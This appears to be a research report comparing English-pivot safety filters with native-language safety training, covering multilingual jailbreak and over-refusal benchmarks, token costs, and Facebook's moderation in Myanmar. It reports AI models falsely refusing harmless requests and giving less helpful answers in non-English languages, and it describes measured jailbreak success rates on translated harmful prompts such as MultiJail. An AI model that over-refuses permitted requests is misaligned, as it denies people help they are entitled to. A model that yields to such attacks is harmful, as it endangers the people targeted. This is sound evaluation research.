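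A system's refusal rate can also be a poor guide to its understanding in languages with plenty of text. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) compares how AI systems respond in several languages to coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. One system refused almost always but recognised next to nothing about the situation, and another did the reverse. Chinese, the best-resourced language in the comparison, had the fewest refusals.

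### Refusals of harmless requests

A test made up only of harmful requests also misses false refusals, such as a refusal to help the user with rats in her kitchen.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated several English test sets into 11 languages and tested two small open models on them. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests in English. In the other languages, the rate ranged from 13.0 per cent in Chinese to 23.7 per cent in Bengali, and the increase was statistically significant in all 11.

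On harmful requests, the same model looked safer in Bengali than in English. Its average harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was 1.4 out of 100 in Bengali, compared with 6.5 in English, and it refused 60.0 per cent of a set of adversarial requests, compared with 18.9 per cent in English. A developer who tested only harmful requests might conclude that Bengali had no safety gap and needed no pivot.

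Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite fault. It refused 97.5 per cent of XSTest's unsafe requests in English, but 80.6 per cent in Bengali and 69.5 per cent in Turkish. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that a pooled safety score would hide the difference between the two models, which need different fixes.

Translation may have affected these figures, because some XSTest requests depend on English double meanings. A separate model gave the translations the same harmful or harmless label as the originals in 92.6 per cent of cases. But it mislabelled 11.3 per cent of the English requests, so its disagreements cannot show how often translation changed the meaning.

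Evidence on false refusals is scarce for low-resource languages, where an English pivot is most likely to be useful. *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that MORBench, a multilingual test of harmless requests that look borderline, leaves these languages out. *TukaBench* includes harmless requests in six African languages. Models often refused nearly half of them overall, but the clearer difference from English was a higher rate of off-target answers. Evaluations therefore need to count unusable answers as well as false refusals. They also need to check the language of each answer, because switching into English made some of the models trained on RefusEU look safer than they were.

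### Separating the model, the language and the request

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives unsafe answers, but not why. If a fifth of a model's answers to Bengali requests are unsafe, the model may be weak in every language, Bengali may be difficult for every model, or a few badly translated requests may account for many of the failures.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The Stanford team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how much its answers vary. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of its ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million responses.

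The team modelled the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms in the first inner bracket describe the model: θ_j is the general robustness of model j, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L than that general level would suggest. Those in the second describe the test. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of that one prompt in that language. The multiplier α_i is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

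The data alone cannot determine all these quantities, because raising γ for Bengali would have much the same effect as raising τ for every Bengali prompt. The team therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of τ were small. In a simulation with known answers, this method usually picked suitable prompts, but it did badly when half of the prompts were harder outside English and none were easier.

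In 22 of the 61 configurations, the models were more vulnerable in English than in any other language tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These 22 are not independent cases, because they consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. When the team used only one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models.

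The difference was largest in Grok. With reasoning switched off, its models gave unsafe answers to 35.4 per cent of the English prompts and 18.8 per cent of the Bengali ones, so translating Bengali prompts into English, even perfectly, could nearly double the rate of unsafe answers. DeepSeek's rates averaged about 3 per cent across languages, and Claude's were between 2.3 and 4.4 per cent, so the choice of language could make much less practical difference for those models.

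Incomprehension does not seem to explain Grok's results. A model checked Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages and found signs of incomprehension in about 2 per cent. With these removed, Grok's English rate was still 6 to 10 points above the others. The team did not run this check on DeepSeek or Claude. Whether English is a model's safest language can also depend on the test. On a sample of XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail, and eight Grok configurations no longer showed it.

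The prompt-specific term, τ, also revealed translation errors in the test set. In Bengali, a request for help hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 11 per cent, even though the translators were also native speakers. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but bad translations were much more common among its most extreme values.

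One faulty prompt can affect a general conclusion. The study reports that large prompt-specific gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft highest at an average of 4.02 among the 100 largest gaps. At least seven of the 18 theft entries are the faulty hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. Weapons still average 2.70, so the pattern weakens but does not disappear.

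Some of the English prompts are also doubtful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless in their wording, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer it gains a point for safety, even though it has failed to help a possible victim of fraud.

### Harms that a translated test leaves out

Better translations of MultiJail would not add harms missing from its English source. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that translated tests inherit the harm structure of their source. It instead bases its 25 country-specific types of harm on each country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) similarly criticises existing multilingual tests for relying mainly on translated English data. Even XSafety, which draws mostly on Chinese sources, leaves out the items tied to China. Oppong and colleagues,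 whose LoDNA requests reword harms from an English list, also call for evaluation that goes beyond translated tests and refusal rates.

Newer tests include more local harms. For *IndicSafe* (2026), native speakers translated 6,000 prompts based on social, cultural and political harms in South Asia into 12 Indian languages. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) contains 14,135 items for models that handle both images and text, including risks drawn from Korean social issues. It reports that these local risks expose failures that translated tests often miss. But Korean is a high-resource language, so the result does not show how large the effect is in Yoruba or Bengali.

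Anyanwu and colleagues provide some evidence from Nigerian Pidgin, a lower-resource language, in which the attack success rate was 44 per cent for cultural stereotypes and discrimination but 27 per cent for harmful instructions. Part of the difference may arise because stereotypes are harder to recognise than harmful instructions in any language.

A translated test is especially likely to overstate how well English pivoting works, because its Bengali sentences were translated from English and tend to translate back easily. A Bengali speaker's own request may use slang or refer to a local institution that the translator handles badly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that what it calls composite harms often change meaning in translation, which leads safety systems to miss them.

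### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has to choose between two safety filters for Bengali. One translates each request into English and classifies the translation. The other was trained on examples originally written in Bengali. The numbers in this example are invented.

In real use, 10 per cent of harmful requests involve local harms and 90 per cent involve general ones, such as fraud. The translator preserves the meaning of 95 per cent of requests. When it does, the English filter catches 90 per cent of general harms and 30 per cent of local ones. When it doesn't, the filter misses the request. The share of harmful requests that the pivot catches is therefore

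0.95 × (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.798, or 79.8 per cent.

The developer's test set, however, was translated from an English one. It contains only general harms, and the translator preserves the meaning of 99 per cent of its sentences. On this test the pivot catches 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1 per cent.

The native filter needs no translation and catches 85 per cent of general harms and 70 per cent of local ones. In real use, where 90 per cent of harms are general and 10 per cent are local, it catches 83.5 per cent overall (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70).

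| Filter | Score on the translated test (%) | Harmful requests caught in real use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot | 89.1 | 79.8 |
| Native filter | 85.0 | 83.5 |

The developer would choose the pivot because it leads by 4.1 points on the test, although the native filter leads by 3.7 points in use. The pivot scores 9.3 points higher on the test than in use. About 3.6 of those points come from translation errors that the test rarely triggers, and the other 5.7 come from local harms that the test omits.

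With these numbers, the native filter is better in use whenever local harms exceed about 1.2 per cent of harmful requests, because the two filters are almost equal on general harms after accounting for translation errors. If the English filter caught 95 per cent of general harms, however, the pivot would catch 84.1 per cent in use, slightly more than the native filter. The calculation also leaves out false refusals, which could again change which filter is better.

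### Testing with the pivot on and off

A developer who calls a pivot temporary has to run the same requests with the pivot on and with it off, and publish the results for each language. The Bengali set should include harmful requests that Bengali speakers wrote themselves, some about local harms, and harmless requests that resemble them. Judges should record whether each answer is harmful, a refusal, useful or unusable, and which language it is in. A separate test should check whether the model understood the request.

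Each prompt also needs to be run several times, because *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that models' answers to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages. Native speakers should check at least a sample of the automated judgements, because GPT-5.2 agreed with human raters less in Bengali than in English. Agreement averaged 0.73 in Bengali and 0.96 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, though the comparison covered only 30 answers in each language.

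Any condition for removing the pivot has to include a test of whether the model understands requests in the other language. If the condition covered only attack success and false refusals, a model that answered every Bengali request with nonsense would meet it, because nonsense is neither harmful nor a refusal.

How well a model understands a language also affects how a developer should interpret changes in its safety score. If a new version understands 80 per cent of Yoruba requests and the old one understood 8 per cent, the attack success rate with the pivot off may rise even if safety training has improved. The two versions are comparable only on requests that both understood.

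## What each approach costs and who pays

A developer who has measured the safety gap for Bengali still has to pay to close it. An English pivot needs little preparation but adds a cost to every request, whereas native safety training costs a lot upfront and less afterwards. Bengali speakers also face higher bills, less helpful answers and harms that the safeguards miss.

### The engineering case for one English safeguard

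With an English safeguard, a developer writes one policy on fraud and trains one team of reviewers to apply it. Every blocked request reaches them in English, so they can compare a Bengali case with a Swahili one. When a new scam appears, the developer changes one rule or retrains one classifier, and the fix covers every language. Adding a language only requires a machine translation system, and these systems already cover far more languages than safety datasets do.

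The translator and the English guard sit outside the main model's weights, so a developer that replaces the main model can keep them, but has to repeat any safety training on the new weights. Separate safeguards for 50 languages would need 50 sets of examples and tests, and the safeguards would become inconsistent if staff updated only some of them.

The case for pivoting through English is strong for harms that look much the same everywhere, and for languages where the realistic alternative is no safeguard. It is weaker on fixing errors, because developers can fix a policy mistake in one place, but a translator can fail differently in each language, as Upadhayay and Behzadan found with X-Guard. Reviewers who read only the English version also can't see what the translation lost.

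### Running costs and starting costs

The full pivot adds two translation calls to each request. The main model can't start until the first translation is ready, and the user then waits for the second. The lighter design with an English guard adds one translation and one guard call. These can run while the main model drafts its answer, so the delay may be short. Both designs need a translator that keeps up with slang and new names for drugs or scams, and someone has to retest it after each update.

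Native training depends on people who speak the language. Peppin and colleagues describe Aya, an open project in which 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries produced over 200,000 human-curated annotations in 65 languages, although a few people often did most of the work in a given language. The project also had problems that money alone would not have solved. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out, and the Armenian coordinator left because of another conflict.

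The developer then has to train the model, test it with native speakers and repeat both steps for each new model. The developer can reuse the examples, but they become outdated. Peppin and colleagues note that keeping safeguards against toxic text up to date is onerous because languages change.

### The price of a token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. A tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, learns its vocabulary mostly from English text, so it tends to split other languages into more tokens. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that using ChatGPT cost close to five times as much in many Indic languages as in English. It also found that speakers of the languages that cost more and worked less well were often the people least able to afford the service.

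The premium has since fallen sharply for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens each language needed per English token.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
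| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 5.04 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 6.11 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has developed its own tokeniser, but independent results agree with theirs. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) also found that the premium for Bengali fell from 5.89 in GPT-4 to 1.72 in GPT-4o. In GPT-4o, premiums were still 5.91 for Amharic and 8.10 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

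Script alone doesn't explain the differences in token counts. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, yet it needed 2.37 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English in a small set of programming lessons compiled by Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*. Yoruba's accents and underdots may be one reason. The tokeniser also matters a great deal. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured a token premium for Khmer of 2.43 with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 with a tokeniser from Mistral.

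Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of running a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each using 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. With GPT-4o, the bot would cost about $600 a month in English, $1,030 in Bengali and $3,000 in Odia.

Premiums like these can make the full pivot cheaper than answering directly. Suppose GPT-5 handles one of those chats and the much cheaper GPT-5 mini translates. By a rough calculation from the list prices that Arimbur and colleagues collected, the pivot lowers the cost of a Bengali chat from 0.86 to 0.84 cents and that of an Odia chat from 2.51 to 1.17 cents. The calculation ignores the instructions to the translator and any hidden reasoning, and assumes GPT-5 mini translates well enough. If GPT-5 also translated, the Bengali chat would cost 2.21 cents.

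Long conversations could strengthen the cost case for pivoting. As Serval points out, many systems send the whole history back to the model at every turn, so the extra cost of a language that needs more tokens keeps growing in absolute terms. A system that stores the translated history incurs this extra cost on each message only during translation, because the main model then processes the history in English. Native safety training doesn't change the tokeniser, so its users still pay the extra cost.

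### Paying in helpfulness

Safety training can also make a model less helpful with harmless requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether this loss is larger outside English. They compared four open models with versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and they define the safety cost in language L as

Cost(L) = P(the version without refusals gives the more helpful answer | L).

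A cost of 50 per cent means that the two versions are equally helpful. The gap for a language such as Korean is its cost minus the English cost. Each comparison is between two versions of the same model in the same language, so a general weakness in Korean should not count as a cost of safety.

The requests had to look sensitive but be harmless, like the question about killing rats. Yoon and colleagues took 100 from each of three test sets, XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table shows the costs in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. The last column covers only pairs of answers of similar length, because a judge may favour longer answers.

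| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Gap | Gap for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, without written reasoning | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude in their abstract that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but their figures support this for only two of the four models. Llama's average cost in other languages was almost the same as in English, though it was 4.6 points higher in Arabic and 6.0 points lower in Chinese. With Qwen3, the cost was highest for English speakers. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3's safeguards failing to engage in other languages. Their results fit that explanation poorly, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7 per cent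 of MultiJail requests in English and 3.5 to 10.2 per cent in the other languages.

Gemma's cost figures are below 50 per cent, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version in every language, and by a wider margin in English. Part of that preference may reflect damage from removing the refusals, which lowered Gemma's average on general tests from 66.0 to 62.2, so the gaps between languages are more informative than the figures themselves. On ordinary requests that don't look sensitive, Gemma's gap fell to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the inequality seems to come from the safeguards.

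Some of the loss in helpfulness comes from refusals. Gemma refused 22 of the 100 OR-Bench-Hard requests in English, 33 in Korean and 53 in Vietnamese. On the two easier sets, refusals differed much less between languages, and the loss came mostly from answers with fewer practical steps or less detail. A test that counts only false refusals would miss these less helpful answers.

The study did not test a pivot. With Gemma, a full pivot might help Vietnamese speakers, because the model would write its answer in English, the language in which its safeguards reduce helpfulness least. With Qwen3, it might hurt them. The results also don't extend to the languages where a pivot matters most, since the study covers neither Bengali nor any African language.

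In a smaller experiment relevant to English-only safety training, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 English safety examples to one copy's training data and 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples to the other's. The safety cost was 57.9 per cent in English but averaged 41.6 per cent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so only English speakers lost helpfulness. This is a good result for speakers of the other four languages only if the model also learned to refuse harmful requests in those languages, which the experiment did not measure.

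### When native training pays for itself

A developer who looks only at its own accounts can compare the two approaches with a simple formula. Let F be the one-off cost of native training for a language, m its yearly upkeep, c the extra cost that the pivot adds to each request and q the number of requests a year. After T years the pivot has cost cqT and native training has cost F + mT. The two are equal when

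T = F / (cq − m).

If cq is no larger than m, native training never pays for itself.

In this invented example, native training costs $60,000 at first and $12,000 a year afterwards, and the pivot adds $0.0004 to each request. At the list prices above, $0.0004 is about the cost of using GPT-5 mini to translate a Bengali request whose English version has 165 tokens.

| Requests a year | Yearly cost of the pivot | Yearly saving from native training | Time to repay $60,000 |
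|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $200,000 | $188,000 | Under four months |
| 100 million | $40,000 | $28,000 | 2.1 years |
| 50 million | $20,000 | $8,000 | 7.5 years |
| 30 million | $12,000 | $0 | Never |
| 5 million | $2,000 | −$10,000 | Never |

On private costs alone, the pivot is a stopgap for large languages but permanent for small ones. A developer could promise in good faith to remove it once native training becomes affordable, but for a language with 5 million requests a year, it never would. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee enough requests either. Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers, but if the system is expensive or unhelpful in Bengali, fewer people will use it and q will stay low.

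Two likely changes would each make the pivot last longer still. If the price of translation halves, the threshold rises from 30 million requests a year to 60 million. If the developer instead has to spend another $30,000 each year to train and test a new model, yearly upkeep becomes $42,000 and the threshold rises from 30 million to 105 million. For a full pivot in a language such as Odia, c may be negative, and then no number of requests would justify native training on cost alone.

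### Cheaper data, shared data and the cost of harm

The result depends heavily on the cost of training. Filling in translated templates or training a model on its own English behaviour takes far less labour than hiring writers in every language. Peppin and colleagues add that merging a safety-trained model with a general one is much cheaper than further training. If such methods cut both F and m to a tenth, training would pay for itself in 7.5 years for a language with 5 million requests a year, which is still too slow if the developer replaces the model every year or two.

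Pooling languages changes the answer more. The formula treats each language as a separate project, but *How I Aligned Your Model* trained on 44 languages together and also improved safety in languages outside the training data. Forty languages with 5 million requests a year each would total 200 million. If one joint run cost the same $60,000 and $12,000 as before, it would pay for itself in under 11 months, so a small language's own traffic may not have to cover the cost of training. But these savings come from machine-made data that starts from English requests, so they support replacing the pivot with English-derived training more than with native training. Addressing local harms would still require native speakers.

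Peppin and colleagues want public money to pay for those speakers, through open test sets and long-term annotation in endangered languages. The economic argument is sound, because one developer's use of a dataset leaves it available to every other. Suppose data accounts for three-quarters of both F and m, and a public body pays for it. For a language with 50 million requests a year, the developer would then recover its costs in under 11 months instead of 7.5 years. For a language with 5 million, it still would not recover them, because its remaining upkeep of $3,000 a year exceeds the $2,000 cost of pivoting. Public datasets alone would therefore help middle-sized languages most, and the smallest would also need help with training and testing.

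The formula also omits the cost of harm. If one in every thousand requests is harmful, the smallest language has 5,000 harmful requests a year. In the earlier invented example, the native filter caught 3.7 percentage points more of them than the pivot did, or 185 more a year. Native training would cost the developer $10,000 a year more than the pivot, so preventing that harm would offset the extra yearly cost if each of those 185 requests did at least $54 of harm on average. To recover the initial $60,000 within three years as well, the average would have to be about $162. One successful request for a bank PIN could cost the victim more than that, although many missed requests would harm nobody.

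The victim bears that loss unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay, so the cheapest choice for the developer may be the more expensive one overall. But counting harm can also favour the pivot. If the only affordable native data is poor, a model trained on it may miss more fraud or refuse more questions about rats than the pivot does.

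## What developers and researchers have done so far

Developers often have little financial reason to replace an English pivot in a smaller language, though some may do so anyway or under outside pressure. Social media companies faced a similar decision before AI chatbots became common, since they had to moderate posts in languages that few of their staff could read. Facebook's handling of Burmese in Myanmar shows what one company relied on first, what failed and what it built later.

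### Burmese posts and English-speaking reviewers

In 2012 about 1 per cent of Myanmar's population used the internet. By 2016 nearly half had a mobile phone subscription, and phone companies had begun to let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes how Facebook moderated posts from the country. In 2014 it had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. At an outsourced centre in Manila, English speakers reviewed posts from Myanmar. A former worker there recalled telling Facebook "I don't know the language" and letting the company deal with suspected hate speech. Users could post in Burmese, but the form for reporting a post was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak.

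Facebook also depended on a manual form of English pivoting, in which the people complaining had to do the translation. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped Myanmar's government contact the company after deadly riots in 2014, told Reuters that "we had to translate it into English for them".

Machine translation was unreliable too. In 2018, Facebook's post translation feature turned a Burmese call to kill every "kalar" (a slur for the Rohingya minority) in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". An English guard model would have no reason to block that sentence. The mistake is evidence of how bad Burmese-to-English translation could be, but it doesn't explain why Facebook missed the post, because Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech.

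By August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos on Facebook attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of which had been online for up to six years. By then, about 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown. Euronews (2018) quotes United Nations investigators who called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", although they saw some improvement in the preceding months. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) admits that the company was "too slow" and says that users rarely reported bad content in Burmese because of problems with reporting tools and font display, and because they did not know the rules.

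Some of the failures had little to do with language, and better translation would not have fixed them. Activists spent six weeks reporting a post that called an aid worker a traitor. Facebook eventually explained that it had rejected their reports because they had flagged the photograph instead of the comment above it. Former reviewers told Reuters that they sometimes had only a few seconds for each post, and that their training encouraged them to leave doubtful posts up.

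### Native reviewers and Burmese-language software

Facebook replaced much of this arrangement. In 2015 it had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or one for every 1.8 million. By June 2018 it had about 60 for 18 million users, or one for every 300,000. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* later put the figures at about 99 reviewers for 20 million users. An interviewee pointed out that this was still one reviewer for every 202,000 users, compared with a global average of one for every 115,000.

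BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) is the main account of Facebook's changes in Myanmar. Facebook commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR, a consultancy, kept editorial control. The assessment describes software that worked in Burmese and picked out posts for people to review. According to Facebook's own figures, its systems found 52 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017.

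That is a large change in six months, but the figure covers only posts that Facebook removed, so it leaves out any that neither users nor software noticed. The share can also be high because users report few posts, which Facebook said was the case in Burmese. BSR did not audit the numbers.

Part of the work dealt with fonts rather than teaching software about hate speech. Many people in Myanmar used a font system called Zawgyi, which let them type the same word in several ways, while the international standard, Unicode, allows only one. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as a first step towards Unicode. Frontier Myanmar reports that the switch would make posts easier to track.

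Facebook kept its rules global. BSR consulted about 60 people and found that they were mostly worried about enforcement. One called Facebook's rules "mostly fine", and many wanted more detailed guidance on how to apply them in Myanmar. Facebook therefore moved the job of judging posts to Burmese speakers but did not ask them to write separate rules. A similar division might work for language models, although the views of about 60 people who agreed to take part in a Facebook-funded study cannot show that most people in Myanmar accepted the rules.

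The change also came late. BSR notes that local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped inflammatory messages. Six local groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." One person BSR interviewed said Facebook seemed to have outsourced the job to local organisations that could not afford to do it.

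In its reply to the assessment, Facebook (2018) pointed to a dedicated Myanmar team and a plan to add more native-speaking reviewers. BSR expected other countries to ask for the same and suggested criteria for choosing among them, such as the severity of the risk and Facebook's share of the market. Under those criteria, speakers of a small language could wait a long time for similar support if nothing terrible had happened yet. Even in Myanmar, one interviewee had to point out the need for material against hate speech in minority languages such as Shan, Karen and Mon.

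### Myanmar in 2025 and 2026

*Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, from Facebook's parent company Meta, says that BSR's recommendations led to significant investment in moderation. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) gives some idea of the result. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. It watched each post for a month, reported those that remained, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

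| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before the organisation reported anything | 132 | 100 |
| After its reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

More than half of the posts disappeared without the organisation's help, which suggests that Facebook's systems caught many of them. But some users may have deleted their own posts, and Facebook shows the same notice either way. The posts are not a representative sample, because the organisation found them through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals. It also reported particularly dangerous posts at once and left them out of the count, so the table does not show how Facebook handles the worst cases.

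The reports and appeals achieved very little. Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closed some cases automatically at a deadline, but cannot prove it. If so, Facebook's ability to read Burmese made no difference to those cases. The study included no English posts for comparison, so it cannot show that language was the reason 84 posts stayed up.

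Facebook has also reduced its moderation everywhere. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share that Facebook found before users reported it fell from 95 per cent to between 66 and 74 per cent. The organisation does not claim that this reduction caused the results in Myanmar. Still, a company that builds a safeguard in the local language can later use it less.

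### How far the comparison holds

Myanmar is weaker evidence against English pivoting than it first appears, because Facebook had no working pivot there in 2014. It had almost nobody who could read the posts, and an accurate translator would have greatly helped the English speakers in Manila. People in Myanmar suffered partly because they had no usable safeguard, and the case for a pivot is strongest when no native safeguard exists.

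Chatbots also fail differently from Facebook's moderation in Myanmar. Facebook's reviewers could not understand the posts at all, whereas many models represent a harmful Bengali or Hindi request as harmful and still answer it. Much of the material in Myanmar was hate speech with local slurs, which takes more local knowledge to identify than a request for a script to steal a bank PIN.

Chatbot developers are less likely than social media companies to learn about failures from the public. A hateful post is public, so the people it attacks can find it and complain. Facebook acted on Burmese after years of complaints and international attention, but a chatbot's failures in a small language may attract neither. A fraudster who gets a useful script in Bengali has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. Developers therefore have to find such failures through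 their own tests.

### What researchers have studied

Published research could make up for some of this, but most of it concerns English. A survey by Yong and colleagues found that English-only safety papers outnumbered all others, and that the gap had grown to 83 papers by 2024. About 28 per cent of the nearly 300 publications they collected were unrelated to language-model safety, which left a little over 200 for the comparison. They found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety". Studies of hate speech in a particular language may use neither word, so the search may have missed some non-English work. The gap also widened partly because the whole field grew, and multilingual papers became more common too.

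The survey's other findings are harder to explain in this way. Research on alignment and jailbreaking, the areas most relevant to pivoting, showed the largest imbalances. Papers on privacy and policy were almost all about English. Low-resource languages usually appeared only in long lists. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. A study that broad can report a score for Afrikaans, but it rarely has room to examine which harms matter to Afrikaans speakers.

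Lucas and colleagues screened 3,100 records from research databases and selected conferences, kept 207 studies, and judged that only 18 of those meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English and suggest that the true share is therefore even lower. It seems more likely to be higher, because a paper written in Indonesian is more likely than one written in English to study Indonesian. This probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because the imbalance is so large.

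A more recent review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, began with about 1,500 papers and kept 50. It found more relevant studies than Lucas and colleagues did, partly because it searched preprint collections and looked specifically for multilingual and low-resource work. It excluded purely English studies, so its count can't be used to estimate what share of the field is multilingual. The 50 papers show that the subject now has its own literature, though the review finds fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. It also cites another 2026 review, by Banerjee and colleagues, which found that safeguards weaken sharply when users write in low-resource languages or mix languages.

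None of these counts shows that pivoting caused the neglect. English dominated the data and the research before developers had chatbots to pivot, and a shortage of work in other languages is a reason to use a pivot. Pivoting could still prolong the shortage by making it less visible. To test that, someone would have to compare languages where developers adopted a pivot with similar languages where they did not, and see whether native safety work slowed.

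### Alternatives that researchers have built

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes several safeguards that research teams have built to depend less on English. CultureGuard uses language models to adapt safety data to local cultures, and native speakers check the result. Its guard model, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore, covers local categories of harm and text that mixes languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding training data that had only been translated made it worse.

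SEALGuard, the guard for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on 266,000 prompts, some collected locally and some translated. According to the review, its rate of successful defence was 48 per cent higher than Llama Guard's. These results are good for the languages concerned, but most of those languages have many speakers or a well-funded team working on them, and a strong benchmark result does not mean that a company uses the system.

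Some research still favors translation. The same review includes *Translate, then Detect*, in which translating text into English worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Researchers are improving both English pivoting and its alternatives, and the better choice still depends on the language and the type of harm.

Training a safe model on a new language can weaken its safety, even when the training data is harmless, according to work by Upadhayay and Behzadan cited in the review. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa, for example, may give speakers a more fluent model that refuses harmful requests less often. The team would need to repeat the safety tests in both English and Hausa.

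### What developers report

Yong and colleagues also looked at the developers of leading models. In their May 2025 paper, they took models near the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, and found 24 that came with a system report. Twenty of these supported many languages, but only five reported both safety training and red-teaming in several languages. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.)

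Five is a minimum, because a developer can do this work without reporting it. But outsiders can only check what developers publish, and most of these developers had published nothing about it. The count is more than a year old, and companies have since released newer models, so it can serve as a baseline for judging later reports but doesn't describe current ones. Yong and colleagues credit Meta, OpenAI and Cohere with serious efforts in several languages. Three of the paper's five authors work at Cohere Labs.

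Developers that report multilingual red-teaming may still have missed the languages most at risk. Yong and colleagues observe that such testing mostly covers the languages developers used to fine-tune the model. People can often also use the model in other languages that appeared in its pre-training data, even though the developer has neither trained nor tested it for safety in those languages.

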